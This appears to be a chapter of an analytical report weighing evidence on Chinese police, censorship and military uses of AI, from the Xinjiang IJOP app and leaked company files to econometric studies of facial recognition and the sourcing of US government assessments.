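The state security bureau that used Claude for its daily briefings was a single office, and outsiders learned of it only because it chose an American model. Chinese police forces use AI on a far larger scale, and outsiders have studied their systems more closely than the PLA's. Researchers have reverse-engineered a police app, read leaked company files and compared hundreds of local areas over several years. Their work is the best evidence of Chinese security AI in use, though some of the systems contain less AI than their reputation suggests.

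### The police app in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records on residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Some of the people it flagged ended up in the region's "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives estimates of up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims held in the camps.

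Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the platform. It had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer the app, which means taking it apart to see what data it holds and how it works. The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers. They rebuilt many of the app's screens from its code, and read the code directly for those they could not rebuild.

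They had good reasons to think the app was genuine. Its digital certificate matched that of another app from the same developer, then a wholly owned subsidiary of the electronics group CETC. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots, and official media had described police officers using it.

The app prompted officers to record a resident's height, blood type, political affiliation, religious status, car and bank account. They also had to note whether the person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. One menu listed 36 "person types" for special attention. These included people who had returned from abroad, had more children than the rules allowed, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" or seldom used their front door.

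The central platform also sent officers on "investigative missions". Unusual household electricity use, a person driving someone else's car, or a phone that had gone "off-grid" could trigger one. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched their phone, and reported whether the person seemed suspicious enough to investigate further.

Much of this needs no AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform seemed to run largely on simple conditional statements, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". Some of the cameras that fed the platform had facial recognition, so AI may have supplied many of the sightings. But the researchers could examine only the app, so they could not tell how much advanced analysis the central platform did.

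Human Rights Watch at first mistakenly reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. After Megvii objected, the organization confirmed that the Face++ code in the app was inoperable, which shows that code can be present in a program without being used.

The system also depended heavily on human labour. Since 2014 Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch residents. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red.

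The code showed what officers had to ask, but not how many people they investigated or what happened to them. Leaked police documents later provided some of this information. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a set known as the China Cables. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications.

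In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged one woman on the list because she had received calls from a foreign number. The researchers rang the number and found that it belonged to her sister.

Together, the app and the leaks leave little doubt that police used the platform and detained people because of it. They don't show that it was effective at finding terrorists, its official purpose. Foreign phone calls and high electricity bills are common, so rules based on them will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

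### GoLaxy

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University disclosed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors social media. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). The collection is 400 pages long, according to CPS-VO's *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn*, a summary on an academic network's site.

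According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and generates online personas to deliver messages. They also describe operations aimed at the 2020 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

The public case for the documents' authenticity is mostly circumstantial. Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt political scientist who studied them, told The Record that he was "very skeptical" at first. The New York Times reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that an employee seems to have leaked them in a dispute over pay and conditions. After the newspaper contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The removals suggest that GoLaxy did such work, but they don't authenticate any particular page. Vanderbilt has since published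 the documents, so other researchers can check them.

GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network, profiling people psychologically, or doing any work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. It also said that its products used mainly open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". This last denial does not rule out files on U.S. officials, because a company could build one on every member of Congress from public posts without "specially" collecting anything.

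The evidence that GoLaxy built the system is clearer than the evidence that it used it. In an August 2025 opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Benson and his colleague Brett Goldstein wrote that the company was "already undertaking such operations". The same month, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported only that it "seems to be" doing so. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) wrote more cautiously that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions. German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) counts GoLaxy among the for-profit firms that help the Party shape opinion abroad. The caution makes sense because such firms have reason to exaggerate their work.

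Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so a campaign against Hong Kong's protesters in 2020 probably relied on human writers or much weaker software. There is also no good evidence of how many people GoLaxy's messages reached or persuaded. OpenAI found almost no audience for the two Chinese campaigns it measured in 2026.

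### Geedge Networks

The leak from Geedge Networks is stronger evidence of systems in use, because it includes the company's working files. Geedge sells internet censorship equipment. Its co-founders in 2018 included Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes Geedge and its partner, the MESA Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as an important part of the firewall's research and development.

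The Jamestown Foundation reports that the leak contains source code, field-test reports, software tickets and internal briefings. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Amnesty International, the Tor Project, several other groups and reporters from several outlets spent almost a year reviewing 100,000 documents. Activists then put about 600 gigabytes of files online in September 2025. So much code and so many records that agreed with one another would have been hard to forge.

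Outside measurements also support the leaked files, which describe Geedge's sales of an internet gateway to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The gateway can slow traffic, block VPNs and cut off the internet. According to Lantern, a collection of censorship research, network tests in Myanmar found that access to Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. Myanmar's government may have used other equipment as well, so the tests don't prove that Geedge's product did the blocking. Geedge does not appear to have answered the findings in detail.

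Inside China, Geedge has built provincial censorship systems that are separate from the national firewall, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*. This is good evidence of working censorship but only modest evidence of AI use, because much of the work is comparing internet traffic with known patterns and lists of banned sites, which censors did long before modern AI.

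### AI in censorship, courts and prisons

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, examined AI more directly. The researchers gave Chinese language models 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found that image censorship was built into several layers of the products. Earlier research had dealt mainly with text. Other researchers can repeat this kind of test without a leak or an informant, which makes it the most reliable part of the study.

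The study also covers AI in policing, surveillance and "smart courts". The uses include predicting demonstrations and monitoring the moods of prison inmates, according to a news report copied on Longterm Wiki. OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) summarises coverage that also lists sentencing recommendations among the uses.

These examples show that officials have adopted AI for many tasks, but it is much harder to tell how well it performs them. A judge can ignore a sentence that AI recommends. Software that infers moods from faces has a more basic problem, since it relies on facial movements, which a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found to be an unreliable guide to emotion.

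The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, says it supported the research (*HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). Its support might have influenced the choice of examples, but not how a Chinese model responds to a photograph.

### Does unrest lead police to buy facial recognition?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared places across China to study the causes and effects of police facial recognition. They used three sets of data:

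- **Unrest.** GDELT, an automated database of news reports, recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.
- **Purchases.** Among about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, the researchers found 28,023 between public security bodies and facial recognition companies.
- **Innovation.** They counted the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies had registered with the government.

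The first two measures are broader than they sound. Only about a quarter of the "unrest" consisted of protests. The researchers also identified AI contracts by supplier, so an order for ordinary cameras from Hikvision, which also sells recognition software, might count as AI.

They first compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. A rich prefecture may always buy more technology than a poor one, and this comparison removes that difference. They also removed the effect of nationwide changes in each quarter, such as a general boom in facial recognition.

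They found that one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures spread around their average) more unrest led to about 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. One standard deviation is about 18.5 events for unrest and 3.5 contracts for purchases, so this amounts to one extra contract for about every 27 extra events. Since the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, unrest would explain just a small part of what police bought.

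The timing suggests that police were reacting to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, rose sharply in the following quarter and then fell back. Police bought more surveillance cameras at the same time.

But unrest and purchases could still have a common cause. For example, a factory closure might bring workers onto the streets and also lead officials to expand the police budget. The researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. On a day when protests are breaking out around China, heavy rain might keep people at home in one city while a crowd gathers in a similar city that is dry. The rain is unrelated to either police force's plans, so if only the dry city then buys more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason.

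It is hard to guess which weather encourages unrest, so the researchers took 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted it. They let the weather's effect depend on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

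This method works only if the weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. A storm could also affect purchases by wrecking cameras that police then replace, or by damaging the local economy. Adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result. The researchers also found that weather alone did not predict purchases. This check offers limited reassurance, because weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either. Much of the method's power comes from the information about unrest elsewhere.

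The higher estimate, 0.38, is also partly due to chance. The procedure divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different starting points, the median result was 0.24, close to the 0.20 from the simpler comparison. Unrest probably leads police to buy more facial recognition, but 0.24 is a better estimate of the effect than 0.38.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

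Police buy more facial recognition where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison between places could make the technology look like a cause of protests. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

One standard deviation more in past purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring four extra incidents, a prefecture with those additional purchases would have three extra incidents. The reduction applies only to the unrest that the weather brings about, not to all unrest.

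The estimate is fairly uncertain. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold in two of the four main versions and narrowly misses in the other two. The effect was more than twice as large where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. That makes sense if police need the software to identify people in a crowd and find them later.

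The main weakness is that police do not buy technology at random, even if the weather is random. A force that invests in facial recognition may also recruit more informants or arrest organisers earlier. The researchers found that AI purchases by civilian bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect, so a general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion did not account for the result either. Informants and other covert methods are much harder to measure and could still explain some of the result.

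The paper's text gives 6,557 civilian contracts for comparison, but the averages in its summary table imply about 18,700. The two figures may use different definitions, and the difference does not necessarily affect the conclusion.

Another objection is that GDELT counts only unrest reported in the news. If police who buy facial recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest will seem to fall when it has not. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. Their counts were also close to those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, and the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These are good answers, though none rules out censorship in particular places.

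The study is reasonable evidence that facial recognition helped police contain unrest in the 2010s, though Beraja and colleagues caution that they do not consider AI the main source of China's political stability. No comparable public evidence exists for any PLA system.

### What police contracts did for the companies

The same study found that companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, a rise of 49 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been outpacing others before their contracts, so police had probably not just picked the fastest-growing ones.

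Because any government contract might help a company, the researchers also compared police contractors with companies whose first contract came from a civilian body in a similarly restless prefecture. Police contracts still led to about ten more products in the simplest version. After the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it also means that part of the benefit may come from the value of police contracts rather than anything special about police work.

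One special benefit of police contracts may be access to data, since Chinese police have enormous amounts of video for training facial recognition. Software trained to follow faces through a railway station for the police may also be useful to a shopping centre. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) tested this idea by sorting police contracts by how much surveillance video the local agency could collect.

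They used a method called triple differences, which builds up a comparison in stages. One could first compare a company's software output before and after its contract, then check whether output grew more after contracts with access to a lot of data than after contracts with access to little. But cities with many cameras may also be better places to run an AI business. To remove that advantage, one could make a further comparison with civilian contracts in the same cities, which bring in business but no police video.

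The companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop significantly and substantially more commercial AI software. The main assumption is that an agency's capacity to collect video is a good measure of what its supplier could use. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which videos a company actually used for training. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Bombardini, 2021), an outside economist's discussion of an earlier draft, called the data collection impressive and the paper creative and important.

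The two studies share three authors and cover the same industry, so neither independently confirms the other. Both count software products, which is a weak measure of quality. In a 2021 version of the data paper, Beraja and colleagues warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. *AI-tocracy* found no sign of harm to other facial recognition companies but could not check whether other kinds of AI had suffered.

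### Police AI in other countries

Many governments use AI for policing. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries in 2019, including about half of the advanced democracies. Beraja and colleagues note that Russia has used facial recognition for political control. Chicago's police once kept a list that ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, much as Xinjiang's police classify residents, though for a narrower purpose. RAND researchers found in 2016 that an early version of the list had not reduced homicides.

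China and the United States differ most clearly in what happens after a mistake. In January 2020, police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to limit how its police use the technology. A person whom the IJOP wrongly flagged could lose months or years in a camp, with no lawyer, independent court or free press to turn to. There is good evidence, then, that police in China use AI with fewer limits than police in the United States do.

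### What policing shows about military and intelligence use

Some organisations work for both the police and the PLA. A CETC subsidiary supplied the IJOP, and CETC is also one of the largest winners of the PLA's public AI contracts. Human Rights Watch traced part of the platform's design to a PLA doctrine for linking sensors, communications and command. The PLA has also asked for surveillance and deepfake tools. Police use of these systems shows that Chinese agencies and their suppliers can put large data systems into service, and that officials will accept a great many errors.

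But policing is much easier for AI than war. Xinjiang's residents carry identity cards, register their phones and pass through checkpoints, and an officer can knock on a door to check a doubtful match. Enemy warships aren't registered this way, and their crews will use decoys and jamming to avoid being found. Mistakes also do the police very little harm. A commander who fires on a ferry because software misidentified it as a frigate wastes missiles, gives away his position and may kill hundreds of civilians.

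Some foreign intelligence work, such as tracking dissidents abroad, resembles domestic policing because officers can start from the phone records, old photographs and information about relatives that police at home already hold. They have no such files on most foreign officials, so China's success in watching Uyghurs or petitioners is weak evidence of how well its spies can use AI to recruit an American engineer or break into a foreign ministry's network.

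## Government and congressional assessments

American intelligence agencies have evidence that no outside researcher has, such as intercepted messages and informants' reports, but they publish very little of it. Readers cannot check some of the judgements in the agencies' public reports on China's military AI. The claims they can trace often come from publicly available purchase notices, company reports or think-tank papers.

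### Who writes the assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and publishes their joint view each year, most recently in the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Analysts from different agencies have to agree on the wording. Gabbard told the House intelligence committee that her briefing on the assessment did not represent her "personal views or opinions".

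The Pentagon reports to Congress every year on China's military. It gives Congress a classified version and the public an unclassified summary, according to The Edge Singapore.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission says Congress created it in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. That view is partly fair, since having to propose laws every year gives the commission a reason to look for problems. But its members come from both parties, and it holds public hearings, so outsiders can at least see whom it listened to.

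House committees have the most freedom. Their staff can demand documents from companies and receive classified briefings, and the chairmen decide what to conclude. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) opened an inquiry into Chinese models in April 2026 and already referred to the risks "posed by" those models. The committees had assumed there was a danger and were investigating how large it was.

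### What low, moderate and high confidence mean

American intelligence analysts state separately how likely a judgement is to be true and how good the evidence for it is. Under a 2015 ODNI directive, "likely" or "probably" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent.

Confidence levels describe the evidence. The agencies explained them in a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme:

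- **High confidence** generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade.
- **Low confidence** means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

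Suppose an analyst writes, with low confidence, that a Chinese company is probably building targeting software for the navy. She might put the chance at 70 per cent because one informant said so and the story makes sense. A second informant could easily move her estimate to 30 or 95 per cent. If she had high confidence in the same estimate, a single new report should change it much less.

These rules do not bind Congress. In a report on Chinese telecoms companies, the House China committee classified nearly 109,000 incidents of suspicious internet routing as "high-confidence hijacks", according to Defense One (2026). The phrase was the committee's own label for a pattern in network data. Readers therefore can't assume that "moderate confidence" in a House report is an intelligence agency's rating.

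Secrecy prevents readers from checking the sources behind a government assessment. If the Pentagon wrote that it had read a Chinese engineer's emails, the PLA would cut off that access and perhaps arrest somebody. Officials therefore remove the source and publish only the conclusion. Readers can't tell whether that conclusion rests on three independent informants, one informant, or a newspaper article that an analyst found persuasive.

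### The Pentagon's report

The Department of War published *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* on 23 December 2025, and it was still the latest edition in early December 2026. Most of its information on AI stops at the end of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

The Pentagon's main judgement is that China's defence industry is "researching, developing, and delivering AI capabilities to the PLA". "Delivering" implies that the PLA has received some systems, but the Pentagon does not name any. It also says that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, while the PLA is still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

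The examples are much less impressive than the judgement suggests. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, Chinese companies showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that would control accompanying drones, along with trucks and aircraft that would launch drone swarms. The Pentagon considered the advertised AI features either "aspirational" or "modest". Several other uncrewed systems supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate, but people generally still had to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

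The Pentagon's description of Chinese equipment at an air show as modest is one of the more credible passages in any official report on the subject. The Pentagon asks Congress for money to compete with China, so it gains little by calling Chinese equipment modest, and it could check the sellers' claims against classified information. But the passage covers only products at the show, and the PLA may have better ones that it doesn't display.

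The Pentagon report's section on language models mainly describes what the technology could do. It says these models are "useful" for cyber operations, military decisions and propaganda, and that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to use commercial advances. Both statements would be true of almost any country with a large military and a technology industry. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon had itself just launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to millions of its staff.

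The Pentagon also lists five ways in which China is coping with a shortage of advanced AI chips: getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling, smuggling, building its own, and acquiring foreign designs and engineers. It says that Chinese companies use intermediaries to obtain foreign AI chips, including Nvidia's latest Blackwell generation, and cites as an example Huawei's use of shell companies to get about two million chip components made in Taiwan. Those components were for Huawei's own Ascend chips, so the example is evidence that Huawei evaded controls, but not that anyone obtained a Blackwell chip. None of the Pentagon's examples connects chips to a particular PLA system.

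Others dropped some of this caution when they summarised the report. FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the PLA was "increasing its reliance" on AI. The Pentagon describes investment, experiments and exercises, all of which a military can do without relying on the results.

### The intelligence agencies' threat assessment

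The 2026 threat assessment is broader and covers Chinese weapons in less detail. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and leaves out disinformation. The 2025 edition included a judgement that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. The agencies may have dropped the subject because they changed their minds, wanted a shorter document or had new political leaders. The reason is unclear, so the omission is poor evidence that the PLA has abandoned the plan.

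### The commission's report

The commission's annual report of 18 November 2026 has two long chapters related to AI, one on data and the other on the AI "stack", meaning everything from chips to finished models.

The commission had argued in an August paper that China was treating data as a national asset, which could give it an advantage in AI, according to *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026). In Guancha's fuller account of the reasoning, American companies have nearly exhausted the text on the open internet, while China is collecting data from factories, vehicles and businesses that web crawlers cannot reach. China's many industrial robots produce data that could help it develop better robot software for commercial and military use.

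The commercial half of this argument is stronger. A robot that has learned to pick up car parts has useful experience for a warehouse, and perhaps for loading ammunition, but not for recognising a frigate through fog. PLA officers and engineers have complained in their own journals that the military lacks combat records and tends to keep information on paper. More factory data would not solve either problem. A national supply of personal data could be more useful to China's intelligence services, which might search it for people to recruit or watch.

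The commission's best-known finding on AI is that the PLA is seeking advanced Nvidia chips. AsiaOne reported that the military wanted them "for AI-enabled weapons". The commission reportedly cited purchasing records for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Some of that work could contribute to weapons, but these purposes are broader and vaguer than the news story suggests.

### The House committees' report

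The joint report of 20 November 2026 is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. None of the five main findings mentions the PLA in its heading. The military evidence consists of purchase notices and an annex on the AI company Zhipu. IANS described five notices.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
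|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
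| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

The notices are good evidence that PLA units want Chinese commercial models for several kinds of work, including medical work, since militaries also run hospitals. They are also good evidence that the units will consider more than one supplier. All five notices are requests, and the May notice was only a request for comments, which comes before a tender. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

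The next day, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a story on ChinaTechNews.com, dropped that distinction and said the PLA was "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training.

### The visits to Zhipu

The report's annex claims that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, according to IANS, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

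The claim has three parts, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The first is that certain people entered the building. Phone location data, a visitor log or an informant could show that, each with different risks of error. In a shared office building, for example, a phone's location may not show which company its owner visited.

The committees also had to connect those people to the bureau, which is harder because the PLA has reorganised its cyber units. Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* describes how the PLA split up existing organisations and reassigned their command when it created the force's technical reconnaissance bureaus. An affiliation recorded before the reorganisation could therefore be out of date.

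The last step is to infer a channel from the visits. Repeated visits make a continuing relationship more likely than a single visit would. But the bureau's officers might have been customers watching a demonstration, which would fit the PLA's interest in running GLM on an office network, or they might have been discussing a joint hacking project. "Channel" covers both, though they have very different implications for how dangerous Zhipu is.

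The United States had already restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025 by adding it to the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. That general denial came long before the August visit, so it does not address the new claim.

The committees' warning about Zhipu's technology is easier to check. The House Committee on Homeland Security wrote that an unnamed American developer had found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July and found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI published its findings, and anyone with enough computing power can download the model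 and repeat the tests. The results support the committees' view that the best Chinese models are less than six months behind in this area, but they don't show whether a PLA officer ever visited the company.

### Official allegations about DeepSeek and distillation

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond making its models available to everyone. If true, this would be evidence that the company took part, which the purchase notices do not provide. But the only figure the official gave as evidence was more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in purchasing records of the PLA and defence-linked organisations. Such mentions show that buyers wanted its models, which they could download for free. Reuters could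 not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

Moolenaar made a narrower and better-supported claim in January 2026. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He cited documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia, which are strong evidence of what the company's engineers did. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign that the PLA was using DeepSeek's technology when Nvidia gave the help. In its reply, Nvidia made Huang's argument that the PLA had no need of American technology, but did not dispute that it had helped DeepSeek.

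In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that made a more serious accusation against Alibaba. Citing declassified intelligence, the memo alleged that the company helped the PLA with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, Alibaba called it "complete nonsense", and outsiders had no document to check it against.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's foreign ministry called this an unfounded accusation and a smear (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had not read the specific reports when first asked (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China,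 says FM*).

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It called the allegations groundless, but also said that distillation was a common and neutral practice that American companies used too. The second argument is mostly about whether copying is wrong, and is compatible with the Chinese companies having done it. It also doesn't address the fraudulent accounts and proxy networks in the American complaint, which would not be justified by distillation being common.

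The House report cites the advisory and says that "federal investigations" found such accounts. The original evidence probably came largely from American AI companies, since they can see who uses their models. The two official documents may therefore add little to what the companies had already reported. Even if both allegations are correct, they would not show that the PLA used the resulting models.

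### Where five claims came from

The Pentagon's passages on AI have no footnotes, so readers have to look for their sources by comparing the numbers and wording with earlier publications. Three of the claims closely resemble ones already made public.

The Pentagon's first claim is that Chinese state-affiliated hackers used AI to "inform network reconnaissance, support social engineering, and refine operational commands". In February 2024 Microsoft, working with OpenAI, had labeled the activities of a Chinese group it calls Charcoal Typhoon with terms including "LLM-informed reconnaissance", "LLM-supported social engineering" and "LLM-refined operational command techniques". The Pentagon's wording matches these labels too closely to be a coincidence, but it omits Microsoft's qualification that the group's use of language models was a "limited exploration".

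The Pentagon also states as fact that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had published the same figure as an estimate in January 2025. An earlier House report on DeepSeek was more careful, saying that the company "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*.

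The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the figure of two million Huawei chip components in March 2025 and attributed it to government officials. If the Pentagon took its number from the think tank, it was repeating a government claim that had come to look like outside research. The figure may well be correct, but the two publications would count as one source.

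The other two claims rest on PLA purchasing records. The State Department official and the House committees both used them to show the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, as Cheung and Lau had independently. The commission used them to show the PLA's interest in Nvidia chips, as CSET and WireScreen had. The records are genuine evidence, but these six sources should not be counted as six independent confirmations, because they all used the same kind of record.

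Of the five claims, two come from purchase notices, one from a company's report, one from a research firm's estimate and one from a think tank quoting officials. Government analysts may have confirmed any of them with secret information, but the published reports don't say so.

A made-up example shows why it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that a report of this kind is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. A second should raise it to 90 per cent if it is independent, but should leave it at 75 per cent if it copied the first.

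Witnesses at hearings also repeat claims first published elsewhere. Lin (2026), a witness before the commission, cited CISA and FBI advisories in his testimony on cyber operations. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited a Washington Post investigation and the research group Epoch AI when he testified to the House China committee. Witnesses should cite their sources, but it is misleading to cite the hearing later as evidence that Congress has established the claim.

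### The case for trusting secret evidence

Secret intelligence collection could help most where public evidence is weakest, which is on whether PLA units use the systems they ask for. An intercepted complaint from a brigade that its new software keeps crashing would be better evidence of use than a large number of tenders. Intelligence agencies also employ people to challenge one another's conclusions, and members of Congress with the right clearance can ask to see the underlying evidence.

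Intelligence agencies have sometimes been right when well-informed outsiders were not. In late 2021 and early 2022, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, while several European governments and many analysts doubted it. Anyone who insisted on seeing the intelligence before acting would have been slower to prepare. The agencies have also made famous mistakes, so the record supports giving their judgements weight but not accepting them all.

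Assessments of China's military AI are harder to verify than the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites could photograph the Russian troops, and the invasion soon confirmed the warnings. Satellite images cannot show whether a command post uses a language model, and China may not fight a war that tests it. Even if an agency stole the PLA's own evaluation of its software, it would still have to judge whether the officers who wrote it had been honest with their superiors.

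An agency's published judgements deserve the most weight when it explains how sure it is, separates what it knows from what it expects, and reports facts that do not help its case. The Pentagon's account of the Zhuhai Airshow does the last two. The anonymous official's statement about DeepSeek deserves much less weight because it went well beyond the only evidence the official described. Classified evidence might justify the statement, but for readers without access, it is a reason to look for evidence of DeepSeek's cooperation, such as a contract or an employee's testimony.

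## How claims about a rival feed competition: models, history and surveys

Officials who warn about China's military AI usually want their own government to act. Chinese officials can also read the warnings and watch what that government does next. If they respond with new programmes, an exaggerated claim may become more accurate. Political scientists have studied this process since the early Cold War, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons.

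### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which takes similar steps in response. Even if neither wants a war, each arms because it can't be sure how the other will use its weapons, and both may end up poorer and less safe.

Robert Jervis, who developed the idea of the security dilemma in the 1970s, argued that it is most severe when attackers have an advantage over defenders and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is unclear whether AI favours attackers, but much of it is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. For example, the cyber range that a PLA unit in Anhui wanted could serve either purpose.

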